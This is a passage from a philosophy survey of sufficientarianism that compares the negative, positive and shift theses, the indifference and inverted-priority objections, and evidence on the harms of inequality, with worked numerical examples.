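Shields gives up the negative thesis because it leaves sufficientarians unable to object to huge inequalities, or to regressive policies, among people who have enough. He proposes instead that the threshold marks "a discontinuity in the rate of change" of how much each further benefit matters.

The definition is easier to follow as a function. Let *m*(*w*) be the weight of our reason to give one more small unit of benefit to somebody at level *w*. This is the marginal weight. Its rate of change is the slope of the curve we get by plotting *m* against *w*, and the shift thesis requires this slope to change abruptly at the threshold. Here is one function that does so:

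*m*(*w*) = 10 − 0.09*w*, for *w* below 100

*m*(*w*) = 100/*w*, for *w* of 100 or more

The weight is 10 for somebody with nothing, 5.5 at a level of 50, 1 at the threshold of 100, 0.5 at 200 and 0.25 at 400. On a graph, it falls in a steep straight line to the threshold, then in a shallow curve that approaches zero without reaching it. The weight falls by 0.09 per unit just below the threshold and by only 0.01 per unit just above it.

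A smooth prioritarian curve has no such corner. If we value outcomes by adding up square roots, the marginal weight is 1/(2√*w*), which is 0.1 at 25, 0.05 at 100 and 0.025 at 400. This curve also starts steep and flattens out, but gradually, and its slope is about −0.00025 both just below and just above 100. A prioritarian who cares more about the worse off will choose a steeper curve, which will also be smooth.

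With a corner of this kind, the weight of a benefit changes very little as a person crosses the threshold. The unit that takes someone from 99 to 100 counts for about 1.045, and the next unit for about 0.995. On other views the weight itself drops at the threshold, as when each unit below it counts 50 times as much as each unit above. Shields's definition seems to cover drops too, since a weight that jumps at 100 has no well-defined rate of change there. Reasons can also satisfy the definition by weakening either faster or more slowly after the threshold. The positive thesis adds that people below the threshold matter more.

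The negative thesis is a limiting case of the shift thesis. To see this, we can multiply the part of the function above the threshold by a number *h*, so that it becomes *h* × 100/*w*, and ask how much A must have before (A, 99) is better than (100, 100). B's missing unit counts for 1.045, and A's units above 100 together count for *h* × 100 × ln(A/100), where ln is the natural logarithm. A needs just over 101 units if *h* is 1, about 284 if *h* is 0.01, and about 3.5 million if *h* is 0.001. When *h* reaches zero, no amount is enough, because benefits above the threshold have no weight. This is the equal-value reading of the negative thesis, applied to each person who has enough even while others don't. To get the total-benefit reading, we replace the upper curve with a horizontal line at some height above zero, so that every unit above the threshold counts the same whoever receives it.

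Shields accepted in 2017 that supporters of the negative thesis believe in one particular shift, from some distributive reasons to none. His definition therefore counts them as sufficientarians, along with people who think that equality or priority still matters above the threshold.

Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, reports a suggestion by Gustaf Arrhenius that blurs the line between these curves and prioritarian ones. Arrhenius thinks prioritarianism consists of many small shifts, which would make Shields's view, with its single shift, a minimal form of prioritarianism. This isn't quite accurate for smooth curves, which have no corners, but a curve with enough small corners can come as close as we like to a smooth one. We could also round off Shields's corner between 99.9 and 100.1 without noticeably changing the ranking of any real policies. The rounded curve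 would be prioritarian and the original sufficientarian. That distinction is worth making only if there is some reason for the corner to be where it is.

### Reasons that we can fully satisfy

Shields looks for such a reason in the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that some demands can be met completely. If you need money for a bus ticket, having the fare meets that need completely. More money might still be useful to you, but for other reasons. Shields calls reasons like this satiable. Once a person has enough to satisfy such a reason, it no longer supports benefiting them further, though our other reasons still do. The overall case for benefiting that person therefore changes.

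His most developed example is autonomy, which he describes as living by one's own authentic judgments. He argues in *Just Enough* that we have a weighty reason to form our beliefs about the good life under conditions of freedom, which requires some degree of autonomy. A person has to be well informed, able to give reasons for her views, and disposed to exchange reasons with others in public deliberation. Once she meets these conditions, her beliefs count as freely held and this weighty reason is satisfied. Shields imagines Bernadette, who has many options, can make long-term plans, and can usually spot contradictions in her judgments. We might still want to increase her autonomy, but only if this would make her life go better, which is a different kind of reason.

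Huseby doubts that autonomy is satiable. Someone may be perfectly free from coercion, but she could always have more options or deliberate better. He grants that at some point additional options would make no practical difference. But by then there would probably be no reason at all to give her more autonomy, and the principle would look like the negative thesis again. If the shift comes earlier, Shields has to say where, and Huseby finds differing suggestions in the book. One is the level at which we can fully respect a person's answer when asked whether she wants more autonomy. Severely oppressed people with very few options may be well above that level, even though they plainly do not have enough.

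Shields can partly answer this with the bus ticket example. Money has no maximum amount, but the ticket has a price, so a reason can be satiable even if the good is not. Shields needs a purpose that requires a definite amount of autonomy, and holding one's beliefs freely is a reasonable candidate. But he hasn't said how much autonomy that requires, so we can't yet tell whether the shift comes at a level that a sufficientarian would want to call enough.

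A satiable reason also need not produce a corner. Suppose the weight of the reason is (100 − *w*)²/1,000 below the threshold of 100 and zero above it. Its slope falls to zero at the threshold, so if we add it to a smooth curve for all our other reasons, the combined curve has no corner there, even though one of the reasons has stopped applying. Shields is therefore right to say only that a satisfied reason is *likely* to cause a shift.

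He also argues that reasons we can never fully satisfy can produce a shift if their weights cross. For example, one reason for giving people a good might have a weight of 500/*w*, where *w* is the amount they already have, while another always has a weight of 5. The first is stronger until people have 100, and the second is stronger after that. Shields counts this crossover as a shift, and it is one if the stronger reason alone determines how much a benefit matters. But if both reasons favour giving the person the good, it seems more natural to add them, and 5 + 500/*w* is a smooth curve.

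The argument works better for reasons that conflict, as when Shields explains what makes a parent good enough to keep the right to raise a child. The child has an interest in the best possible upbringing, which someone else might provide, and the parent has an interest in being a parent. On this account, a parent is good enough if the shortfall from the best alternative is no greater than the significance of the parent's interest. This is a sensible way to think about custody, but it makes "enough" depend on the weight of the competing interest. In the numerical example, if the constant reason had a weight of 4 instead of 5, the crossover would move from 100 to 125.

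Nielsen thinks a single bent line misrepresents Shields's view. He would draw two lines, one for our reason to bring people up to the threshold and another for all our other moral concerns, which determine what we should do once people reach it. Shields then has to say how the two compare when someone is still below the threshold. If we weigh them against each other, another concern could be strong enough to favour someone who already has enough. For example, we might help a responsible person above the threshold rather than a reckless person below it. Nielsen thinks this reduces sufficiency to one consideration among many. If sufficiency always comes first, a tiny gain below the threshold outweighs any gain above it, and Shields would face an objection he himself raises against the negative thesis.

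Shields chooses to weigh them. He doesn't believe any disadvantage is so important that relieving a tiny amount of it matters more than every other benefit. He accepts that a sufficiency principle can be at most one part of a full account of distributive justice, but doesn't say what the other parts are. Vandamme calls this agnosticism about inequality above the threshold, as opposed to Frankfurt's indifference to it. He thinks Shields in effect concedes that there are no good reasons for the negative thesis. Shields's own judgment is only slightly milder, since he believes the indifference objection will always have force against that thesis.

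### Ranges on a scale

Timmer defines sufficientarianism without using any of the three theses. On his account, sufficientarians make three claims:

- The continuum claim: at least two of the ranges that matter for justice are on one scale, as "not enough money" and "enough money" are.
- The priority claim: we have non-instrumental reasons to give benefits in some ranges priority over benefits in others.
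- The deficiency claim: the lower a range is on the scale, the more priority it has.

Each claim excludes a different view. Rawls gives some benefits priority over others, but these are of different kinds, such as liberties and income, so he rejects the continuum claim. Prioritarians put everyone on one scale but do not divide it into ranges, so they reject the priority claim. The deficiency claim rules out giving priority to people above the threshold, a view Timmer can see no possible reason to hold.

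Timmer argues that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view fits this definition, although it may seem not to. Nussbaum holds that justice requires a threshold level of ten central capabilities, including bodily health and play, and that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Timmer says each capability has its own scale and threshold. Suppose that Rich has enough of two capabilities, Poor lacks the first and Superpoor lacks the second. Poor has priority over Rich for benefits in the first capability, and Superpoor has priority over Rich for benefits in the second. Nussbaum's view leaves open whether to help Poor or Superpoor, which Timmer's definition allows.

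Timmer thinks the shift thesis implies all three of his claims. This is clear if the weight of benefits drops at the threshold. It is less clear if only the rate at which the weight falls changes there, because benefits just below and just above the threshold then have almost the same weight. Benefits in the lower range still count for more, but any prioritarian view gives more weight to benefits at lower levels.

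The choice of definition most affects how pluralists are classified. Larry Temkin, who defends equality, also thinks that the urgency of great suffering or need may explain much of the priority we give to the very badly off. People who treat the negative thesis as essential regard him as a rival of sufficientarianism, while Timmer counts him as a sufficientarian who gives sufficiency a minor role. Timmer welcomes this result because it shows that Temkin and other sufficientarians agree that thresholds matter and disagree only about what else does. It also means that Temkin, like them, has to answer objections to thresholds.

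Nielsen finds the same result strange when it follows from Shields's definition. Sufficientarians and egalitarians disagree about the value of equality, he says, and we can't settle that by relabelling one of them. He would reserve the name "sufficientarian" for people who think sufficiency is the only thing that matters or the most important thing. Shields answers that if we treated egalitarianism the same way, only people who cared about equality above all else would count as egalitarians, and the levelling-down objection would always defeat their view.

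The definition of sufficientarianism affects what a defence of it can establish. Timmer argues that the indifference objection does not threaten sufficientarianism as such, because it applies only to particular principles for the range above the threshold. This is true by his definition, but it does not help someone who believes, with Frankfurt, that sufficiency is all that matters about how money is distributed.

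### Preventing harms

Shields's curve and Timmer's ranges both put deprivation and affluence on a single scale. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, prefers to avoid such a scale and to understand the positive thesis as a demand to protect people from particular harms, such as hunger, destitution and insecurity. She calls the alternative, on which sufficiency is just an angle in a prioritarian curve, "kinky prioritarianism".

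She contrasts the two with the case of a starving stranger. Once the stranger has had enough food, he cannot benefit nutritionally from more. He might still gain from friendship or interesting work, and we may have utilitarian, prioritarian or egalitarian reasons to help him get these, but sufficiency has "run its course". On a continuous scale of benefits, he can always be given another unit. Anyone who uses the curve must explain whether the reasons for giving it are weaker versions of the reason for feeding him or reasons of a different kind.

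Casal adds that people more readily recognise a claim to food or shelter than an endless series of claims to be made better off. The curve also makes pain and poverty look too much like a shortage of pleasure and wealth, and it may be redundant. Some studies suggest that people stop reporting greater satisfaction once their resources pass a certain level. If so, prioritarians can already explain why resources matter less above that level without giving the threshold any importance of its own.

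She also argues that the negative thesis makes no sense if sufficiency is only a kink in a prioritarian function, because the function gives priority to the worse off above the threshold. This is correct for a curve that keeps sloping downwards after the kink, but it doesn't count against the shift thesis as Shields defines it, which also allows the curve to become flat.

Casal's view is closer to Shields's than the contrast suggests. The stranger's hunger gives us a satiable reason to benefit him, and if we plotted the weight of all our reasons for benefiting him, the curve would probably change where the hunger ends. The harm explains why the curve changes there. This is an advantage, because the harm sets the threshold and nobody has to pick a point on a continuous scale. But hunger and insecurity also come in degrees, so someone still has to decide how much hunger counts as deprivation,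 and whether to relieve one person's severe hunger or several people's mild hunger.

Understanding sufficiency as harm prevention doesn't support the negative thesis, and Casal doesn't use it that way. She says the combination of the positive and negative theses faces decisive objections within a single generation. For relations between generations, she proposes a different second thesis, that once everyone has enough, we lose our best justification for further damaging the environment.

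### Where the objections apply

The main objections to sufficiency views have different targets:

- **Indifference objection** (sufficiency views ignore unfair inequality among people who all have enough): the negative thesis, on either reading.
- **Inverted priority objection** (small gains for people near the threshold come before large gains for people far below it): none of the three theses, only the rule of maximising the number of people who have enough.
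- **No-threshold objection** (moral importance never changes sharply at any level): the shift thesis, especially if the weight drops rather than bends, and the negative thesis as a case of it. It also applies to the positive thesis if the threshold is supposed to matter in itself.
- **Arbitrariness objection** (even if there is such a level, no good reason fixes where it lies): any thesis on which the threshold matters in itself.
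- **Excessiveness objection** (absolute priority for people below the threshold sacrifices too much of everything else): lexical priority, which the positive and shift theses don't require. The negative thesis implies it on the equal-value reading, if gains above the threshold count for nothing even while some people lack enough.

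## Indifference to inequality among people who have enough

We can state the indifference objection to the negative thesis as an argument:

1. If the negative thesis is true, inequality never makes a distribution worse in itself, or less just, when everyone has enough.
2. Everyone can have enough while some people have more than others for unfair reasons.
3. Unfair inequality makes a distribution worse in itself, or less just, in at least one respect.
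4. So the negative thesis is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise only restates the thesis. A defender of the thesis therefore has to deny either that inequalities among people who have enough can be unfair or that such unfair inequalities make a distribution worse.

Critics mostly rely on cases. In one of Casal's, a hospital that already gives all its patients adequate care receives a donation of luxuries, and the administrators give these to a few favoured patients instead of sharing them out. In another case, which Knight quotes, Casal thinks it deeply unfair that some people get advantages, contacts and opportunities merely by being born into a rich family while others inherit almost nothing, even if everyone has enough. Larry Temkin imagines two people with "plenty" who apply for the same job, and an employer who rejects one of them because of his race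 or religion. The rejected man will still have a perfectly fulfilling life. Temkin thinks the rejection is unjust anyway, though he grants that compassion would give us a further reason to object if the man were needy.

Most people probably share these reactions. But the employer and the hospital administrators treat someone badly, and we might be objecting to that. Nobody needs to have done anything wrong in the inheritance case, so it is a better test of whether the inequality itself matters.

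### Transfers between people who have enough

Knight credits a more formal version of the objection to Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug. Suppose A has 300 units and B has 110, and we move 50 units from A to B. Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, the result, (250, 160), is an improvement. The negative thesis violates this principle on both of its readings. The result is no better on the equal-value reading, because both people still have enough, or on the total-benefit reading, because the total is still 410.

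The total-benefit reading also has the less welcome implication that it can favour taking from a worse-off person to benefit a better-off one. Suppose we can take 10 units from B and give A 11, so that (300, 110) becomes (311, 100). Both people still have enough and the total rises from 410 to 411, so this counts as an improvement. A sufficientarian who ranks outcomes by their totals above the threshold therefore favours the transfer rather than being indifferent to it. Utilitarians accept such transfers at every level, and this sufficientarian has to accept them among people who have enough.

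Someone who believes the negative thesis can consistently reply that the Pigou–Dalton principle holds only when the recipient lacks enough, so the violation alone doesn't refute the thesis. But the thesis is incompatible with the unrestricted principle. Knight points out that sufficientarians could satisfy the principle above the threshold by giving priority to the worse off there too, but they would then have abandoned the thesis.

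### The Rich and the Super-rich

Some philosophers find it just as obvious that inequality among the very fortunate doesn't matter. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, asks us to choose which of two groups in Beverly Hills should receive fine wine:

| Outcome | 10 Rich | 10,000 Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets wine | 80 | 90 |
| The Rich get wine | 82 | 90 |
| The Super-rich get wine | 80 | 92 |

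The figures measure welfare, not money, on Crisp's own scale, where the threshold is somewhere below 80. Crisp thinks it absurd to give the Rich priority. He concludes that once people reach a certain level, the fact that some are worse off gives us no reason to favour them.

The case does not count against every kind of prioritarian. In Crisp's illustration of how a prioritarian might weigh benefits, the unit that takes someone from 1 to 2 counts for 100, the next for 99, and so on, down to 1 for the unit from 100 to 101. With these weights, the wine is worth 21 + 20 = 41 for each Rich person and 11 + 10 = 21 for each Super-rich person, which gives totals of 410 and 210,000. (Crisp gives 390 instead of 410, a slip that doesn't affect his argument.) A prioritarian who simply adds up weighted benefits will therefore give the wine to the Super-rich, as Crisp recommends.

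Crisp argues against a prioritarian who gives less weight to the number of beneficiaries the better off they are. He considers this view because simple addition has the ugly result that chocolates for 15,000 people at a welfare level of 98 outweigh a gain of 50 units for each of ten people at level 1. If the discount for numbers is steep enough, 10,000 Super-rich people count for less than ten Rich ones. That seems absurd, but the fault could lie with the discount rather than with giving priority to the worse off.

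Crisp also makes the stronger claim that there would be no reason to favour the Rich even if the groups were the same size and the benefits equal. Every prioritarian disagrees, but could reply that the difference is easy to overlook, as with Frankfurt's well-to-do and very rich. With square roots, the wine counts for only about 6 percent more when it goes to a Rich person.

Suppose that Warren Buffett is much less well off than Bill Gates, though both are extremely well off. Benbaji finds it utterly implausible that this gives us any reason to benefit Buffett instead of Gates. He thinks Buffett is doing so well that the question of priority doesn't arise, and he rejects the explanation that there is a reason but it is too small to see.

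Benbaji then considers a harder case. Jones and Smith have both had long and happy lives, and both need treatment to survive. We can give one of them ten more years or each of them five. It seems unfair to give all ten years to one man. Benbaji answers that anyone who needs a life-saving drug is badly off *now*, however good his life has been, and that an arbitrary choice between the two would be disrespectful. This is reasonable, but it narrows his claim mainly to indifference about luxuries, since some people who have had enough over their lives still have urgent needs. Benbaji himself calls the Gates and Buffett case "by no means conclusive".

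Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, suspects that Crisp's Beverly Hills example misleads us. The names of its two groups suggest a film star who makes $20 million a picture and another who makes $1 million, and we may assume that they are equally well off because neither lacks anything money can buy. Temkin also recoils from giving either group more wine while millions of children die of preventable causes. Crisp (2003) replies in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*. He concedes that the names are misleading, but says that the two groups are the only people in existence and that we should imagine being a god who can rain down wine on either of them. This removes the dying children from the example, but we may not have the same intuitions about these imagined groups as we do about actual rich people.

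### What a compassionate spectator would want

Crisp also has a theory of why priority should run out. Since Adam Smith, philosophers have often worked out what justice requires by imagining an impartial spectator who puts herself in everyone's position. If she is simply benevolent, she will count equal benefits equally, whoever gets them, and agree with the utilitarians. Crisp thinks a virtuous spectator would also be compassionate, and so would have a special concern for people who are badly off. Once someone's life is good enough, compassion no longer applies, and she is merely benevolent towards them. (Crisp uses the same point to fix his threshold.)

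A natural objection is that we can feel compassion for people with good lives. Crisp discusses someone well above the threshold who has a severe headache. He says the spectator would want to relieve it out of benevolence rather than compassion, because "compassion" in his theory means the special weight she gives to the interests of the badly off. In his reply to Temkin, he adds that he has modified the ordinary virtue so that it tracks just claims. This protects the theory from counterexamples about ordinary compassion. But if the spectator feels compassion only where people have just claims to priority, we need to know who has such claims before we can know what she feels, so her compassion cannot show us that people above the threshold have none.

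The principles the spectator would choose also depend on which virtues we give her. Crisp acknowledges that a "tough-minded" spectator would choose different ones. A spectator with a sense of fairness would presumably object to the treatment of Temkin's job applicant. Crisp considers making justice her virtue, but replies that we are still trying to find out what justice requires. That is true, but leaving out fairness also settles the question in advance.

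Crisp has two reasons for leaving fairness out. One is the levelling-down objection, which is no threat to prioritarians. The other is a hypothesis about the origin of our belief in fairness. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who finds no berries and is angry with a companion who finds many. His anger would subside if the companion dropped all the berries into a pond. Through natural sympathy, he comes to feel the same anger when his child does worse than another child, and then when one stranger does worse than another. Over time this feeling develops into a principle of fairness. Crisp first called the original emotion envy and later resentment, and he thinks the principle's dubious origins cast doubt on it.

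Temkin finds this deeply implausible. People can condemn inequality between ancient clan leaders and their followers without envying anybody, and we usually sympathise with a complaint of unfairness only if we think it reasonable. Crisp answers that he means a more primitive sympathy, which operates before we assess anything. But even if he is right about where the principle comes from, that doesn't show it is false. Vandamme makes this point about envy, and it applies to resentment too. Compassion presumably also grew out of primitive sympathy, so Crisp needs to explain why this origin discredits the principle but not compassion. Benbaji notes in *Sufficiency or Priority?* that envy has nothing to do with the priority view, since prioritarians attach no importance to differences as such. The hypothesis therefore gives us no reason to stop favouring the worse off at 100.

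### People who have enough by any standard

Richard Arneson objects that sufficientarians give someone just above the threshold no priority over someone living in heavenly bliss. According to Benbaji, Crisp responds that such examples show only that the threshold should be higher. Benbaji calls this move "a two-edged sword" for anyone who also gives people below the threshold absolute priority, because a higher threshold makes such priority harder to justify. Still, Crisp's response means that critics need examples in which everyone has enough under any sensible threshold.

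Temkin gives an example about his daughters, Andrea and Becky. Both will have long, healthy lives, deep friendships and fantastic careers, but Andrea will be slightly better off in every way. Andrea is also lucky enough to find a $20 bill every week on her walk, and it always thrills her, while Becky never finds one. Temkin says that if he saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. Becky doesn't envy her sister, and her life isn't lacking in any important respect, so he thinks neither envy nor compassion can explain his preference, and he appeals to fairness instead. He adds that his preference would be stronger if everyone else in the world were better off than Becky. A prioritarian cannot explain that, because Becky's own level of well-being would be the same.

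Crisp agrees that Becky should find the money, but only because she would enjoy it more. For Andrea, he says, it would be just another windfall. But Temkin says that Andrea never loses the thrill, and we can also stipulate that they would enjoy it equally. Crisp then changes the example so that Temkin cannot get the bill to Becky but can kick it into a stream before Andrea sees it. If the inequality is unfair, there is some reason to kick it, which Crisp cannot accept. But this is the levelling-down objection again. A prioritarian can leave the bill for Andrea here and still prefer that Becky find it in the original example.

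In Knight's simpler example, the only two people in the world are Advantaged, who is at 999, and Most Advantaged, who is at 1,000. They are the two most advantaged people who have ever lived. Knight thinks we have slightly more reason to help Advantaged. The example avoids the distractions of the Beverly Hills example, but the effect it is supposed to reveal is tiny. If we value each person's level at its square root, a further unit counts for only about 0.05 percent more if it goes to Advantaged. I doubt that anyone's intuitions are that sensitive, so a sufficientarian who has no intuition in favor of helping Advantaged doesn't need to explain why.

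Knight's second version is more persuasive. In it, Advantaged has one unit less than Most Advantaged only because someone who has since died racially discriminated against her in Most Advantaged's favour. If we have one unit to give, Knight thinks we should surely give it to Advantaged and undo the harm.

### Wrong acts and unfair outcomes

In a remark Knight quotes, Huseby says of discrimination that sufficientarians have "ample reason to reject such practices" without believing that equality is valuable in itself. It is disrespectful, and employers shouldn't discriminate against anyone, rich or poor. This explains what is wrong in Temkin's case without mentioning how well off the applicants end up, and it also explains what is wrong in Casal's hospital case if the administrators owe all their patients impartial treatment.

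Knight replies that a rule against discriminating doesn't explain his own case. The person who discriminated is dead, so there is no longer any act to forbid, yet the outcome still seems bad. The rule is therefore not enough, but Huseby could add that we have reason to repair past wrongs, just as we have reason to return stolen property even when the owner is rich. To test whether this is our reason, we can suppose that the victim had other advantages and ended up at 1,000, while the person who gained from the discrimination is at 999. If we still want to give the victim the extra unit, we are repairing a wrong, not favouring the worse off. Many people would probably still want to, in which case Knight's example doesn't show that distribution matters above the threshold.

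The inheritance case is harder for Huseby. Parents who leave money to their children need not disrespect anyone, and there is no earlier wrong to repair. He could say that the government acts wrongly by allowing large inheritances. But he would have to explain why this is wrong if the resulting inequality doesn't matter, and it is hard to see how he could do so without appealing to the distribution.

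### Gaps that push people below the threshold

*Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* instead denies that everyone in the critics' cases has enough. For Axelsen and Nielsen, people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in each central area of life, such as health, education, political freedom and social standing. Plenty in one area cannot make up for a lack in another. Temkin's applicant may have plenty of money, but an employer who treats his race or religion as inferior damages his social standing and self-respect, so he lacks enough in an area that matters.

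Axelsen and Nielsen reply that inequality can itself leave people without enough, because some goods are positional, meaning that their value to you depends on how much of them others have. Suppose a society gives its aristocrats two votes each and everyone else one. The ordinary citizens still have one vote each, but it now gives them less influence, and the law treats them as inferior. Axelsen and Nielsen conclude that these citizens have too little political influence and respect in absolute terms. Wealth can have similar effects, since the very rich can buy influence and status. A sufficientarian may therefore have to insist on near equality in some areas, such as political influence, and on limits to inequality in others that affect them, such as wealth.

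This reply justifies a good deal of redistribution, but only where a gap leaves someone without enough. Knight observes that it would fully answer the critics only if every inequality above the threshold left someone without enough, which Axelsen and Nielsen don't claim. They say that if we could remove the effects of wealth on status, influence and the like, they would not be troubled that one person can afford a yacht and a mansion while another has a decent flat. They therefore accept that inherited wealth without those effects would not be unjust, a conclusion Casal finds implausible.

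The job applicant is also a harder case for Axelsen and Nielsen than he first appears. Suppose that he lives in a society with almost no prejudice, never learns why he was rejected, and soon finds an equally good job. One secret act of discrimination probably doesn't put him under significant pressure. If Axelsen and Nielsen say that it does, having enough comes close to meaning that nobody treats you unfairly, and the threshold no longer explains the injustice. Otherwise, they need Huseby's answer as well.

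### Evidence on the harms of inequality

How much inequality this reply rules out in practice depends on how inequality affects people. Deveaux (2017), in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms*, draws on the Whitehall Studies of British civil servants. The first study, which began in 1967, followed more than 18,000 of them and found that men in the lowest grades had three times the rate of heart disease of men in the highest. Smoking, obesity and other lifestyle factors accounted for only about a third of the variation in deaths from heart disease. None of these men was poor, and the researchers attributed much of the difference to stress and a lack of control at work. Deveaux takes such findings to show that inequality can harm people who have enough.

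Studies of mental health and well-being are more mixed. Tibber and colleagues (2022), in *The association between income inequality and adult mental health*, cite one meta-analysis that found a 19 percent higher risk of depression in more unequal populations, and another that found a weak association between inequality and mental health problems in general. Their own review covered 42 studies and about 7.7 million people. According to *Perspectives in poverty and mental health*, it also linked higher inequality to worse mental health. By contrast, Sommet and Elliot (2022), in *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*, found that inequality's effects on happiness and self-reported health were equivalent to zero.

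The largest analysis so far, published by Nicolas Sommet and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, supports the second view. Centre LIVES's *Meta analysis challenges link between economic inequality and mental health* reports that the analysis combined 168 studies with over 11 million participants, and that the average effect of economic inequality on well-being and mental health was equivalent to zero. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*, the researchers rated 80 percent of the studies at high risk of bias, although they had more confidence in the null results than in the negative ones. They also found that inequality was associated with worse mental health in low-income samples, and with lower well-being where inflation was high but higher well-being where it was low.

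These results are compatible with the Whitehall Studies, which compared people of different ranks, whereas Sommet and colleagues compared more and less equal places. Low rank may harm someone's health even if living in an unequal county has no effect on the average resident. People's beliefs about inequality may matter too. *Mind the gap* (2025), a study of 71 countries, found that perceived inequality predicted personal well-being more strongly than objective inequality did.

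If the average effect is close to zero, Axelsen and Nielsen's reply probably covers fewer real inequalities than they suppose. This would make the indifference objection more pressing, because sufficientarians would have to tolerate larger gaps. The harm in low-income samples fits their view better, since people with low incomes are the most likely to be near or below the threshold. The studies of well-being provide little evidence about political influence, which was the point of the example about votes.

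None of this evidence can show whether inequality matters *in itself*, so Frankfurt can accept all of it. Even if inequality harms nobody, Temkin can still think it unfair that Andrea has all the luck, since he never assumed that her luck made Becky's life worse. The evidence is relevant only to the reply that gaps push people below the threshold.

### Satiable values, taxes and agnosticism

In a later article that Knight quotes, Nielsen suggests that the values relevant to justice are satiable, and that the threshold is the point at which nobody can have any more of them. If so, people who have enough cannot be unequal in any way that matters to justice, and the critics' cases are impossible. This is plausible for nutrition, as with Casal's starving stranger, but much less plausible for health, length of life or opportunities, where people who are doing well can nearly always do better.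 Nielsen could say that further gains in these are irrelevant to justice, but the critics deny this, so he needs an argument for it. His suggestion also makes the negative thesis redundant, because there would be no inequalities in these values above the threshold for it to apply to.

Another reply concerns Shields's complaint about regressive policies, which take more from the worse off than from the better off. The philosopher Philipp Kanschik has defended sufficientarians against this charge, and indifference does permit progressive taxation. Suppose that a government needs 40 units, and that A has 1,000 and B has 150. A sufficientarian has no objection to taxing A, which produces (960, 150), or to taxing B, which produces (1,000, 110), since both people have enough either way and the total is the same. If the units were money, taxing A would usually reduce welfare less, which is a reason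 to prefer it on the total-benefit reading. When the loss of welfare is equal, this reason disappears, but most people would still think it unfair to tax B instead of A.

A sufficientarian can avoid all these difficulties by being agnostic about inequality above the threshold, as Shields is. Vandamme says an agnostic may not know whether such inequalities are unjust, or may have a view but decline to defend it. Agnosticism also has practical support, because deprivation is more urgent than inequality above the threshold, citizens may agree more readily to end deprivation than to pursue equality, and a demand that everyone have enough gives governments clear guidance. Vandamme compares agnostic sufficientarianism to feminism, which can identify one kind of injustice without providing a complete theory of justice.

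This agnostic position is sensible, and it avoids the indifference objection because it doesn't assert the negative thesis. But reasons for dealing with deprivation first are not reasons for thinking that nothing else is unjust, and an agnostic cannot claim that sufficiency is the whole of distributive justice. We also can't put off the question until everyone has enough because, as Vandamme points out, affluent societies already provide many services that lie above most sufficiency thresholds, and they have to decide now who should get them.

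## Counting how many people have enough

While some people lack enough, a government has to choose whom to help, and the ideal that everyone should have enough does not settle the choice. Timmer points out that we can give priority to people below the threshold either by favouring benefits to anyone below it or by favouring benefits that lift someone over it. The two conflict when we could either lift one person over the threshold or help someone far worse off who would still be below it. In such cases, the headcount rule always favours lifting someone over the threshold.

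To state the rule formally, let *n*(*a*) be the number of people who have at least 100 units in distribution *a*. Then:

*a* is at least as good as *b* if and only if *n*(*a*) ≥ *n*(*b*)

Frankfurt recommended something like this for cases of scarcity, though he also said that people in need generally deserve higher priority. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) takes a more general definition from the economist John Roemer, that we should "maximize the number of people who have enough" in any situation. Shields lists Roemer among the rule's advocates, but Roemer also made one of the main objections to it, so he seems to have been reconstructing the view rather than defending it.

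The philosopher Dale Dorsey does defend it. In a passage Timmer quotes, he says it is better for more people to have the basic minimum "no matter the arrangements below and above the minimum". Page (2007), in *Justice Between Generations*, applies the rule across time, so that as many people as possible have decent lives regardless of when they live. He thinks this requires stringent cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, because climate change will push many future people below the threshold.

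### The inverted priority objection

Suppose A is at 99 and B is at 1, and we can give A one unit or B 98 units. The outcomes are (100, 1) and (99, 99). One person has enough in the first and nobody does in the second, so the headcount rule favours the first. Equality, maximin, every version of prioritarianism and maximising the total (198 against 101) all favour the second. Under the headcount rule, we would help A, who needs help less, even though B would gain 98 times as much.

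Page presents a starker case as a difficulty for the view he favours. In one outcome, 99 percent of people are at 10 and the rest are at the threshold of 100. In the other, everyone is at 99. The headcount rule ranks the first outcome higher because only there does anyone have enough. In a population of a hundred, it therefore favours keeping one person at the threshold over giving each of the others 89 more units.

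The rule can even favour taking from people who lack enough. If everyone is at 75, moving 25 units from each person in one half of the population to someone in the other half counts as an improvement, though it leaves half at 50 and half at 100. The rule also violates the Pigou–Dalton principle in a more troubling way than the negative thesis does. In an example adapted from Alcantud and colleagues, it ranks (125, 0) above (75, 50), although transferring 50 units from the richer person to the poorer one turns the first distribution into the second. Someone who accepts the negative thesis can say that such transfers don't matter when the recipient already has enough, but in this example the recipient has nothing.

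Page also discusses what he calls hopeless insufficiency, where we could raise everyone from 50 to 99 but nobody to 100. Nobody has enough either way, so the rule gives us no reason to help. He replies that such situations are rare, and that most studies of global development suggest we could lift the poor to the threshold. But even if few whole societies are in this position, many individuals probably are, such as people with incurable conditions that we can only relieve.

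Alcantud and colleagues describe a refined rule that would deal with this case. It compares headcounts first and breaks ties by another criterion, such as total welfare, so it ranks 99 for everyone above 50 for everyone. It doesn't help B in the choice between (100, 1) and (99, 99), because the headcounts there differ.

Adding a lower threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose we first count how many people have at least 50, and count how many have at least 100 only to break ties. Then (99, 99) is better than (100, 1), as it should be. But if A is at 49 and B is at 1, the new rule favours giving one unit to A over giving 47 units to B.

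### Which axiom to reject

Economists have derived the headcount rule from simpler principles, or axioms, which helps us find the assumption responsible for these results. Alcantud and colleagues suppose that well-being has a lowest and a highest possible level. In the examples here, let the highest be 200. They prove that the headcount rule is the only complete and consistent ranking that satisfies four axioms:

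- Monotonicity: making someone better off and nobody worse off never makes a distribution worse.
- Separability: when we compare two distributions, we can ignore anyone who is at the same level in both.
- Prioritarian threshold: there is a level such that having everyone at it is better than having one person below it, however high the others are, provided the others are all at the same level.
- Absolute individual improvement: if one distribution is better than another, raising somebody in it to the highest level cannot make it the worse of the two, whatever happens to that person in the other.

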